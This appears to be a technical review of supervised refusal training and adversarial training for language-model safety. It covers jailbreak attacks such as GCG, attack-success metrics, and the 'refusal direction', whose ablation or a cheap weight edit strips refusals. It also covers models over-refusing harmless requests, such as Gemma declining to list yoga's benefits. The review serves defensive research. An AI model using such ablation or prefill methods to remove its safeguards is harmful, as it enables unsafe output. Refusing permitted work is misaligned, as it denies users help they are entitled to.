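# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Adversarial Training for Safety: Effects on Robustness and Internal Structure

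## What supervised refusal training and adversarial training are

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A model trained only to follow instructions follows harmful ones too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read the first 50 answers one such model gave to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

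The usual remedy is to train the model further to refuse, which developers do in two ways. In supervised refusal training, they assemble a fixed set of harmful prompts, write a refusal for each, and fine-tune the model to reproduce those refusals. In adversarial training, they attack the model while it trains. A program searches for an input that the current model fails to refuse, the model learns to refuse it, and the search starts again. Adversarial training takes much more compute. Researchers disagree about what this achieves, particularly whether the refusals hold up when someone later tries to remove them.

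### The supervised loss

Supervised refusal training needs harmful prompts with refusals ($D_{\text{refuse}}$) and, beside them, ordinary requests with helpful answers ($D_{\text{ordinary}}$). Its loss, the number that training makes as small as it can, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{refuse}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ordinary}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

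where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the written answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The first term is the mean negative log-probability of the refusal given the prompt; *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) gives it, token by token, as the standard safety-tuning loss. The second term is the same quantity on ordinary data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, pool the two sets and take a single average, so that each set counts in proportion to its size.

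If a model gives the three tokens of a refusal probabilities of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss on that refusal is −ln(0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3.3. The unlikely first token accounts for 3.0 of that. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.0.

The recipe of Bianchi and colleagues is typical, and later work reuses it. They drew 2,000 questions from a collection that Anthropic had made by paying people to provoke a model, had GPT-3.5-turbo turn them into instructions and write safe replies (mostly refusals), and checked the replies by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions. In each training step, the program draws a batch of 128 examples, of which about six are safety examples if the mixture holds 1,000 of them. It feeds each prompt to the model together with the written answer, computes a loss from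 the probability the model gives each token of that answer, and averages the losses. It then computes how the average loss would change with each trainable weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Bianchi and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, instead of the full model. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the answers substantially less harmful. The prompts stay the same throughout training, and no part of the step checks whether the model would answer a harmful request if it were reworded.

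*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts, without ordinary data, quickly starts giving the refusal message to harmless prompts as well.

### The adversarial objective

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can make a classifier name the wrong object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that most later work uses. They first fix a set $S$ of changes that the attacker may make, for instance every change that shifts no pixel by more than a given amount. This set is the attacker's budget. Training then minimises over the weights a loss that the attacker maximises within the budget. For refusals, with the ordinary data kept in, the objective reads

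$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{refuse}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\;-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ordinary}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;\Big\}$$

with $x+\delta$ for the prompt after the attacker's change. If $S$ contains only "no change", the supervised loss comes back.

Each training step now has two stages. In the first, the weights are held fixed while the attacker searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the refusal least likely. Mądry and colleagues do this by projected gradient descent: they compute which small move of the input would raise the loss, make it, bring the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeat. In the second stage, the program replaces the original input with the altered one and updates the weights exactly as in supervised training. The attacker searches again at the next step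 because the weights have changed and the old attack may no longer be the worst one.

This formulation is attractive because it guarantees that no change inside $S$ can break the model if the loss is small at the true maximum. The guarantee holds only inside $S$, and only if the attacker finds something close to the maximum. For images, Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that the attacker does. They restarted the search from 100,000 random places around each of several test images, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss. For text, however, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes tests in which a prompt that would break the model was certain to exist and the best attacks of the time still failed to find it. In practice, the "worst case" in the training objective is therefore the worst case that a particular search found.

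Some versions put the harmful answer into the objective too. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, score safety by the log-likelihood ratio between a refusal and a compliant answer. The attacker lowers this score and the training raises it. (Their printed formula divides one log-probability by the other, which would reward compliance; the logarithm of the ratio must be what they mean.)

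### Where the attacker can act

During adversarial training, an attacker can change a prompt in any of the forms it takes, from text to the model's internal vectors. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, and the model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of thousands of numbers. Each layer then takes the current vector for each token as input and adds its output to that vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

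Text is the hardest of the three to attack because words can't be changed by small amounts. The standard search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps tokens in the prompt and keeps the swaps that make a chosen harmful opening to the model's reply more likely. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that GCG needs 20 minutes on one GPU to produce one attack prompt against a model with 7 billion weights. Generating eight new prompts for each of 500 training steps would therefore take about 1,300 hours on that GPU. They instead keep a pool of 180 attack prompts and improve them throughout training. Each step draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on each against the current weights, and then updates the model on the sum of three losses. The first lowers the probability of the harmful opening, the second raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and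 the third is the ordinary instruction loss. Every 50 steps, a fifth of the pool is reset. The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

Embeddings and hidden layers consist of continuous numbers, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly and needs only a few steps. However, the resulting vector may not correspond to any text that a person could type, so researchers have to test whether a model hardened against such vectors also resists real prompts.

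| Form of training | What the attacker changes | Forward / backward passes per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusal training | nothing | 1 / 1 |
| Text-level adversarial training | tokens of the prompt | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | a small vector added to the token embeddings | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | a small vector added to the hidden layers | 11 / 11 |

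The counts come from Yu and colleagues and cover one method of each kind. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes the gradients.

### Attack prompts collected once

Developers often use a method between these two. They collect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) from users, hired testers or an automatic search, write a refusal for each, and add the pairs to the supervised training set. Papers often call this adversarial training, but this report treats it as a richer form of supervised refusal training, because the attacks stay fixed while the model's weights change.

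*Baseline Defenses* tested adversarial training on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, using prompts people had written to provoke a model, because searching for optimised attacks took too much compute. One in five training examples paired such a prompt with a stock refusal. This barely changed how often the optimised attack worked. Without this data, the model answered 95% of plain harmful prompts and 96% of prompts with an optimised attack string. The rates were 94% and 96% when the model trained on the mixture from the start, and 89% and 95% when the harmful prompts were added in a further round of fine-tuning.

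*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports a much more favourable result. Training on plain harmful prompts alone improved resistance to adversarial prompts only slightly. Training on collected adversarial prompts improved it greatly but left the model vulnerable to plain harmful prompts, so it needed both kinds. With the full dataset, defence against jailbreaks from another source improved by 71.9% over the starting recipe. The results probably differ from those of *Baseline Defenses* because these jailbreaks resembled the ones in the training set. Both were of the kind that people write and share, whereas *Baseline Defenses* trained on human prompts and tested on strings from an optimiser. The models and datasets also differed, so the comparison is loose.

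Adversarial training methods also vary in how often they update their attacks to match the changing model. Mazeika and colleagues mention concurrent work by Ge and others that generated new attacks four times during training, rather than once or at every step.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The common measure of all this is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. For $N$ attack prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ aimed at a harmful behaviour $b$, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

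$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,b\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is a classifier, usually another language model, that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. An answer that tries to help and gets the details wrong still counts as a success, so that a stupid model does not pass for a safe one. The number is more delicate than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length to which the evaluator lets answers run could by itself shift the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching tests of earlier papers, and that many of the classifiers then in use failed on easy cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies. Rates from different papers rarely bear comparison.

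The measured effect of training depends even more on whether the attack is fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack reuses the same prompts against every model, while an adaptive attack creates new ones for the model being tested. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds on Mistral-7B, an open model, before and after plain supervised refusal training. The training reduced the success rate of a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks from 72.9% to 15.3%, but only reduced that of GCG, an adaptive attack, from 63.5% to 57.5%.

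An adaptive attack can also be weak. *Baseline Defenses* tested a defence that randomly breaks words into smaller tokens, and designed an adaptive attack made of single characters, which cannot be broken any further. Against Vicuna, another early open model, with the defence on, the adaptive attack succeeded 11% of the time, while replaying the original attack succeeded 52% of the time. A low ASR could always be due to a poor attack, and the only safeguard is to try several attacks and go by the highest ASR.

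A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero under any attack. Real models drift some way towards this, and researchers call the fault over-refusal. The model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones ("How to kill a python process"). With 2,000 safety examples in the training mixture, the model of Bianchi and colleagues gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts of this sort. Lu and colleagues repeated the method on newer models and found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together during training. By the time the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful prompts, they also refused over 20% of the lookalikes.

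A model's rates of compliance with harmful and harmless requests don't always change together, so a paper must report both. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful prompts. The first was trained on answers that opened with a stock apology and then explained the danger, and the second on the explanation alone. Both models complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, the first model answered 39% and the second 71%. The second model did slightly worse on another list of harmful requests, complying with 6% compared with 2% for the first. AdvBench results alone would not have shown that the first model refused most of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

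Adversarial training results need the same care. If the training halves the ASR but also doubles the refusal rate on harmless requests, some of the gain may just be greater caution, which a developer could have achieved with a larger supervised dataset at a small fraction of the cost.

### The refusal direction

ASR treats the model as a sealed box. A second line of research opens it and looks for whatever inside the network produces the refusal. Its central tool comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream just after the end of the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

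$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{h}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{h}(x), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}=\frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the residual-stream vector for prompt $x$ at one layer and one token position. Each layer and position gives its own candidate $\mathbf{r}$, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. This is the refusal direction. To find out what it does, they removed it from every layer and every token while the model ran:

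$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Directional ablation subtracts the vector's component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and leaves everything orthogonal to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ unchanged.

Here is a two-dimensional example of ablation. Let the average vector be (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, so ablation subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average has a component of 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages now coincide, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them. Yu and colleagues use a variant that then adds back the harmless average's component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, here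 (1.2, 1.6), which moves the harmful average to the original harmless average, (2, 1). Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to a harmless prompt has the opposite effect, moving (2, 1) to (5, 5).

In all 13 open models that Arditi and colleagues tested, the largest with 72 billion weights, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga can be dangerous. The direction is a difference between two averages, so it picks up anything that separates the two sets of prompts, and only these changes in behaviour connect it with refusal. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes its effect on the output. Arditi and colleagues leave open whether it represents refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple name.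 Some of their models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so the finding is not limited to supervised refusal training. Internal measurements are needed to determine how the direction changes under adversarial training.

### Three senses of durable safety

"Robust" and "durable" cover several different achievements in this literature, and a model may manage one of them without the rest.

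Most papers use "robustness" to mean that the model still refuses when it meets wordings and attacks that were absent from training. The attacker only needs to be able to send text to the model. The measure is the adaptive attack success rate (ASR), read alongside the over-refusal rate.

Durability against edited activations means that the model still refuses when someone changes its residual stream while it is running. Making such a change requires access to the weights, but is cheap for anyone who has them. Arditi and colleagues showed that a direct edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablation and makes it permanent. For a model with 70 billion weights, the edit cost less than $5 in compute and required no examples of harmful answers. It lowered Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.9 to 79.8.

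Yu and colleagues' measurements on Gemma-7B show that a model can be safer in one of these two senses and less safe in the other. After supervised refusal training, GCG prompts succeeded 54.7% of the time and ablation 44.2%. After embedding-space adversarial training, GCG prompts succeeded 14.9% of the time and ablation 64.4%, so the second model was much safer against attackers who write prompts but less safe against those who edit the model.

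The remaining sense is durability against further fine-tuning of the finished model. Arditi and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmful examples undid the safeguards with little loss of ability, and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them by accident. Neither objective above has a term for this. The attacker in adversarial training changes the input or the activations, but not the weights, which are what later fine-tuning changes. If adversarial training makes refusals harder to train away, that is a side effect, and detecting it requires retraining the model.

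## Theory: what each training objective rewards

Models that refuse every harmful prompt in a training set can arrive at the refusal in different ways. One may have learned little more than to open its reply with an apology, another may rely on a single feature of the prompt, and a third may rely on many. All of them can have a training loss close to zero, so a low loss doesn't show which kind of model training has produced. The outcome depends on which parts of the loss are large during training, which changes the attacker is allowed to make, and how the optimiser updates the weights. Most of the proofs concern models far simpler than a language model, so their conclusions are best treated as predictions to test on real ones.

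### The opening words of a refusal

The supervised loss adds up one term for each token of the written refusal. Suppose that before this training, a model given a harmful prompt assigns the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.02 and, once that token is in place, assigns each of the next 20 tokens a probability of 0.9. The first token contributes −ln 0.02, or 3.9, and the other 20 together contribute 2.1, so the first token accounts for about 65% of the total loss of 6.0. If training raises its probability to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 2.2. Learning new opening words is therefore enough to remove most of the loss, and it may also account for most of the visible change in behavior. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), promoting refusal openings in an unaligned model makes it about as safe as an aligned one.

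Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a version of this argument. They assume that the base model, once it has the first few tokens of an answer, gives each further token of that answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. A model turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when one probability is close to 1, so small changes to the logits then hardly matter. It follows that at these later positions

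$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})\rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the logits. The first update therefore changes mainly the early positions. The later ones stay almost as confident as before, the same bound applies in a slightly weaker form to the next update, and so on through training. At the end, the model's predictions late in an answer are close to those of the base model. That includes its predictions late in a harmful answer, which it can continue as well as it ever could. The proof covers preference optimisation as well as supervised training.

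The weak point is the assumed confidence. Lyu and colleagues measured it in two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5, not to nearly 1. With 0.5 in place of 0.9 in the example above, the first token's share of the loss drops from 65% to 22%. The bound also no longer constrains the probabilities, because at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, a limit that every softmax meets. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do, and they claim only a "soft" form of the assumption. This reply is fair at least for the loss, since much of what remains at the later tokens comes from the choice of wording, and lowering it teaches phrasing more than refusal. The theorem also requires a smaller learning rate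 the more steps the training takes, so it covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason for the same pattern, which doesn't assume a confident base model. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so several terms of the loss contribute to the gradient that passes through those tokens. This argument is looser, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a gradient that arrives through an early token also changes how the model processes late ones.

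The same argument applies to adversarial training on refusals. The attacker changes the prompt but not the written refusal, so the refusal's first token still contributes the most loss. Training differs more when the loss also includes a harmful answer. One common form of embedding-space adversarial training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, and it computes the loss term for that answer's tenth token with nine harmful tokens already in place. This never happens in training on plain refusals. If the token argument is right, a model trained only on complete refusals, with or without an attacker, should tend to continue a harmful answer once someone has written its beginning, and a model trained against harmful answers should do so less.

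### A linear example of the adversarial objective

A simple model illustrates the case for adversarial training. It represents each prompt by five numerical features and refuses when a weighted sum of them is positive. Suppose a harmful prompt has features (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a harmless one has (−2, −1, −1, −1, −1). One rule uses only the first feature, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Another uses all five, with weights (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) divided by 2.83 so that they too have length 1. Both rules classify the two prompts correctly. Because the weights have length 1, the size of the score equals the margin, which is the distance from the prompt to the boundary between refusing and answering.

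| What happens to the harmful prompt | Score, first feature only | Score, all five features |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 2.83 |
| worst change of length 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.43 |
| worst change of up to 1.5 in every feature | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| first feature set to zero | 0 | 1.41 |
| component along (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) removed | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with a budget of length 2.4 defeats the first rule but not the second. Adversarial training with that budget therefore keeps the loss on the first rule high, however large its weights grow, and pushes the model towards the second. The second rule also still produces a refusal when the first feature is removed, because the other four are enough. This is why adversarial training might spread refusal over more of the network and make it harder to remove.

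The third row shows that which rule is more robust depends on the shape of the attacker's budget. If the attacker may shift every feature by up to 1.5, he can reverse four of the five features, and only the rule that ignores those four withstands the attack. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result that adversarial training on such data converges to the rule with the widest margin after the worst change the budget allows, and that different budgets give different rules. The claim that adversarial training spreads refusal out is therefore at best true for some attackers.

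The last row shows an edit to activations. The refusal direction here is (4, 2, 2, 2, 2), which points the same way as (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), so ablating it leaves both rules with a score of zero. A wide margin helps a rule withstand the loss of a feature, but it doesn't protect against losing the whole difference unless the training attacker also removes that direction, as in some experiments with hidden layers. The example therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to defeat directional ablation. This is consistent with the Gemma-7B result of Yu and colleagues, where ablation worked better after embedding-space adversarial training than after supervised training.

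### What plain training would have found anyway

Many rules fit any small training set, so supervised training need not end up with the one-feature rule. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that once the features outnumber the examples, infinitely many rules fit, and only some of them generalise well. Gradient descent favours particular rules among these. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when a linear rule can classify the data perfectly, plain gradient descent converges to the rule with the widest margin, even though the loss has no term for the margin.

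This happens because the loss on an example shrinks exponentially with its score. As the weights grow, examples far from the boundary contribute almost nothing, and only the nearest ones still change the rule noticeably. In the five-feature example, when the weights start at zero, the only gradient points along (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), so plain training produces the five-feature rule in its first step. The example therefore shows what the adversarial objective rewards, but it doesn't show that supervised training must miss it.

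The theory does support a difference in speed. Soudry and colleagues found that the distance to the widest-margin rule shrinks only as 1/log *t* after *t* steps, while the loss falls much faster, as 1/*t*. A developer who stops when the loss looks small may therefore stop long before the margin is wide. Li and colleagues show that training against an attacker whose budget is a length, as in the second row of the table, leads to the same rule at a rate of about 1/√*T* after *T* steps. Attacked examples sit closer to the boundary, so their loss stays larger and the weights keep growing, while the part of the weights that points in the wrong direction stays bounded. Ignoring constants and the number of examples, the formulas imply that coming within 0.1 of the widest-margin rule takes roughly 100 steps with an attacker and 22,000 without. The fast rate requires a budget just below the widest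 margin that any rule can achieve, and nobody knows that margin for a language model. If the budget exceeds it (2.83 in the example), no linear rule can withstand every attack.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. *Position* (2026) notes that the widest-margin result now extends to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. Transformers with softmax attention aren't homogeneous. Developers also usually fine-tune with Adam or a variant of it, and Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam changes the bias. Measuring the trained models is the only way to find out whether supervised refusals depend on fewer features.

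### Attacks the objective leaves out

Adversarial training guarantees nothing outside the attacker's budget. Its loss also averages only over the training prompts, so a prompt unlike them may cause the model to fail even without an attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods lower the worst-case loss around the training prompts but cover the range of possible prompts badly. They think this is why adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests that are translated or put into the past tense. On this view, more varied prompts would help more than a stronger attacker, and they propose generating such prompts with a second language model.

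### Refusing everything

A model that gives the same refusal to every input has an adversarial loss of zero, whatever the attack budget, because no attack on the prompt can lower the probability of a refusal that doesn't depend on the prompt. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) weights the adversarial loss by $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and the loss on ordinary instructions by $1-\alpha$. Only the loss on ordinary instructions penalizes a model for refusing everything, so at $\alpha = 1$ such a model minimizes the total loss.

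Supervised refusal training has the same trivial solution, and an attacker adds pressure towards it. Suppose training adds a constant $b$ to every score in the five-feature rule, and the attacker alters only harmful prompts, as is usual for language models. The harmful prompt then scores 0.43 + $b$ at worst, and the harmless one scores −2.83 + $b$. If training settles where both are equally far from the boundary, $b$ is 1.2. A harmless question that used to score −1 because it contains an alarming word now scores 0.2, and the model refuses it. The boundary has moved towards the harmless side by half the attacker's budget, so the model wrongly refuses any harmless prompt that used to score between −1.2 and 0. The proofs by Soudry and by Li and their colleagues exclude this outcome because their rules have no constant and, in Li's case, the attacker alters both kinds of example.

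The content of the ordinary data should therefore matter more as the attacks get stronger. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones directly limit the shift in the boundary, while recipes and homework questions lie far from the boundary and do little to limit it. If the ordinary data stays fixed, over-refusal should rise with the attacker's budget, and some trained models do end up refusing nearly everything.

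### Short attacks in training, long attacks in use

Many attacks on text append a suffix of meaningless tokens to a harmful request. Longer suffixes work better but are slower to find. Fu and colleagues needed 10.2 hours for text-level adversarial training of Vicuna-7B with five-token suffixes, and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. They wanted to know how long the training suffixes have to be.

Their proof uses a toy version of in-context learning, the ability of a transformer to work out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ points with labels that follow a hidden linear function, a new one for each prompt, and then a query point whose label the model must predict. The model has a single attention layer without the softmax. The attacker appends $M$ further points and may shift each of them by a limited distance to spoil the prediction. For a model trained against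 suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and attacked with suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$, they derive

$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;d+\frac{d^2}{N}+\left(\frac{N\,M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^{2}}\right)^{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates of each point and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The lengths enter only through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Doubling the training length thus covers attacks four times as long: if training on 10 points suffices against 30, training on 20 suffices against 120.

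They then trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. For GCG, the success rate rose with the ratio in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20 tokens already lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every setting. For two other suffix methods, the relation appeared in only some of the models. Two more methods rarely succeeded after training, which left little to correlate. The result supports the practical advice better than the square-root formula, because any quantity that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would have correlated with success.

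Training on longer suffixes helped much less against attacks that don't use a suffix. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token ones. This fits the idea that a larger suffix budget in training gives some protection against other attacks, but that this protection stops growing.

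### Why changes to embeddings might protect against text

Many papers call embedding-space adversarial training "continuous" adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical account of why training against altered embeddings should help a model resist attacks in real prompts.

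They extend the same toy model with an embedding matrix $W^E$, which maps each point to a vector before the attention layer reads it. During training, the attacker shifts these vectors by up to $\epsilon$ each. At test time he has to work on the original points, of which he may shift the last $M$ by up to $\rho$ each. The points stand for tokens, so the question becomes whether practice against one attacker helps against the other. The original training loss is too hard to solve, so they minimise a simpler expression that always lies above it. They also assume that most of the attention weights start at zero and that the embedding vectors have no more coordinates than the points. The trained model then satisfies

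$$\text{error}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W^E$, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions.

The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows, which is the intended result. It also falls when the singular values are similar in size. For singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the sum of fourth powers divided by the denominator is 136.5. Doubling $\epsilon$ reduces this to 16, while keeping $\epsilon$ at 0.5 and replacing all three singular values with their mean reduces it to 2.9.

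The upper bound can fall without the actual error falling. It also treats the trained embedding matrix as fixed, although a different $\epsilon$ would produce a different matrix. In the toy model, doubling $W^E$ and dividing the attention weights by four leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the effect of any shift in the embeddings. Training could lower the adversarial loss this way without making the model any harder to attack through the original points. The analogy with jailbreaks is also loose, because the toy attacker only makes a numerical prediction less accurate, while a jailbreak is meant to elicit a particular harmful answer. A model that predicts numbers also has no equivalent of refusing everything.

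From the bound, Fu and Wang derive a modified method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on unequal singular values to the usual loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}(\theta,\alpha)+\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2\Big\}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}$ is the loss of embedding-space adversarial training. The safety part of this loss, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards a refusal and penalises the harmful answer. Both methods were tested on six open models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The tests also measured how often a judge model preferred these models' answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older model, Davinci003.

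| Model | GCG success (%): original / standard / ER-CAT | Win rate (%): original / standard / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

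Training these models against embedding attacks clearly also helped against text attacks, and it took under 20 minutes per model. But Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% under the standard method.

The evidence that the penalty itself helps is weak. Runs with the penalty had a much better win rate on Vicuna and a somewhat better one on Mistral, but a clearly worse one on Llama-3.1-8B, where a second suffix attack also succeeded more often (9.0% compared with 4.4%). More seriously, the standard runs used $\alpha = 0.5$ and the ER-CAT runs $\alpha = 0.1$. This fivefold reduction in the weight on safety could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness. When Fu and Wang varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1, neither robustness nor usefulness changed much. They attribute this to the way the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, but a penalty with no effect would give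 the same result. Testing the penalty itself would require a run with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty, which is missing.

The more general claim, that training with a larger $\epsilon$ gives more protection against text attacks, is easier to test, provided that the ordinary training data stay the same and over-refusals are counted. Only the token argument gives a hint about how later fine-tuning would affect the finished model. If refusal training has changed little beyond the opening words of a response, later fine-tuning has little to undo, and a method that also changes how the model continues a harmful answer should take longer to reverse.

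## Experiments on supervised refusal training alone

### How far into an answer the training reaches

Researchers can test the idea that refusal training mostly changes the opening words by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, one token at a time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* does this for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer. Both versions of the model read the instruction $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, then predict token $k$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their predictions differ:

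$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero when the predictions agree. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained models continued it much as the base models would have. Both safety-trained models are released chat models, so the result reflects everything their developers did for safety, usually supervised refusal training followed by preference optimisation.

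In the same experiments, forcing the base models to start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" alone cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. With only "I apologize" as the opening, about 14% of answers were harmful in both models. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its answers to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

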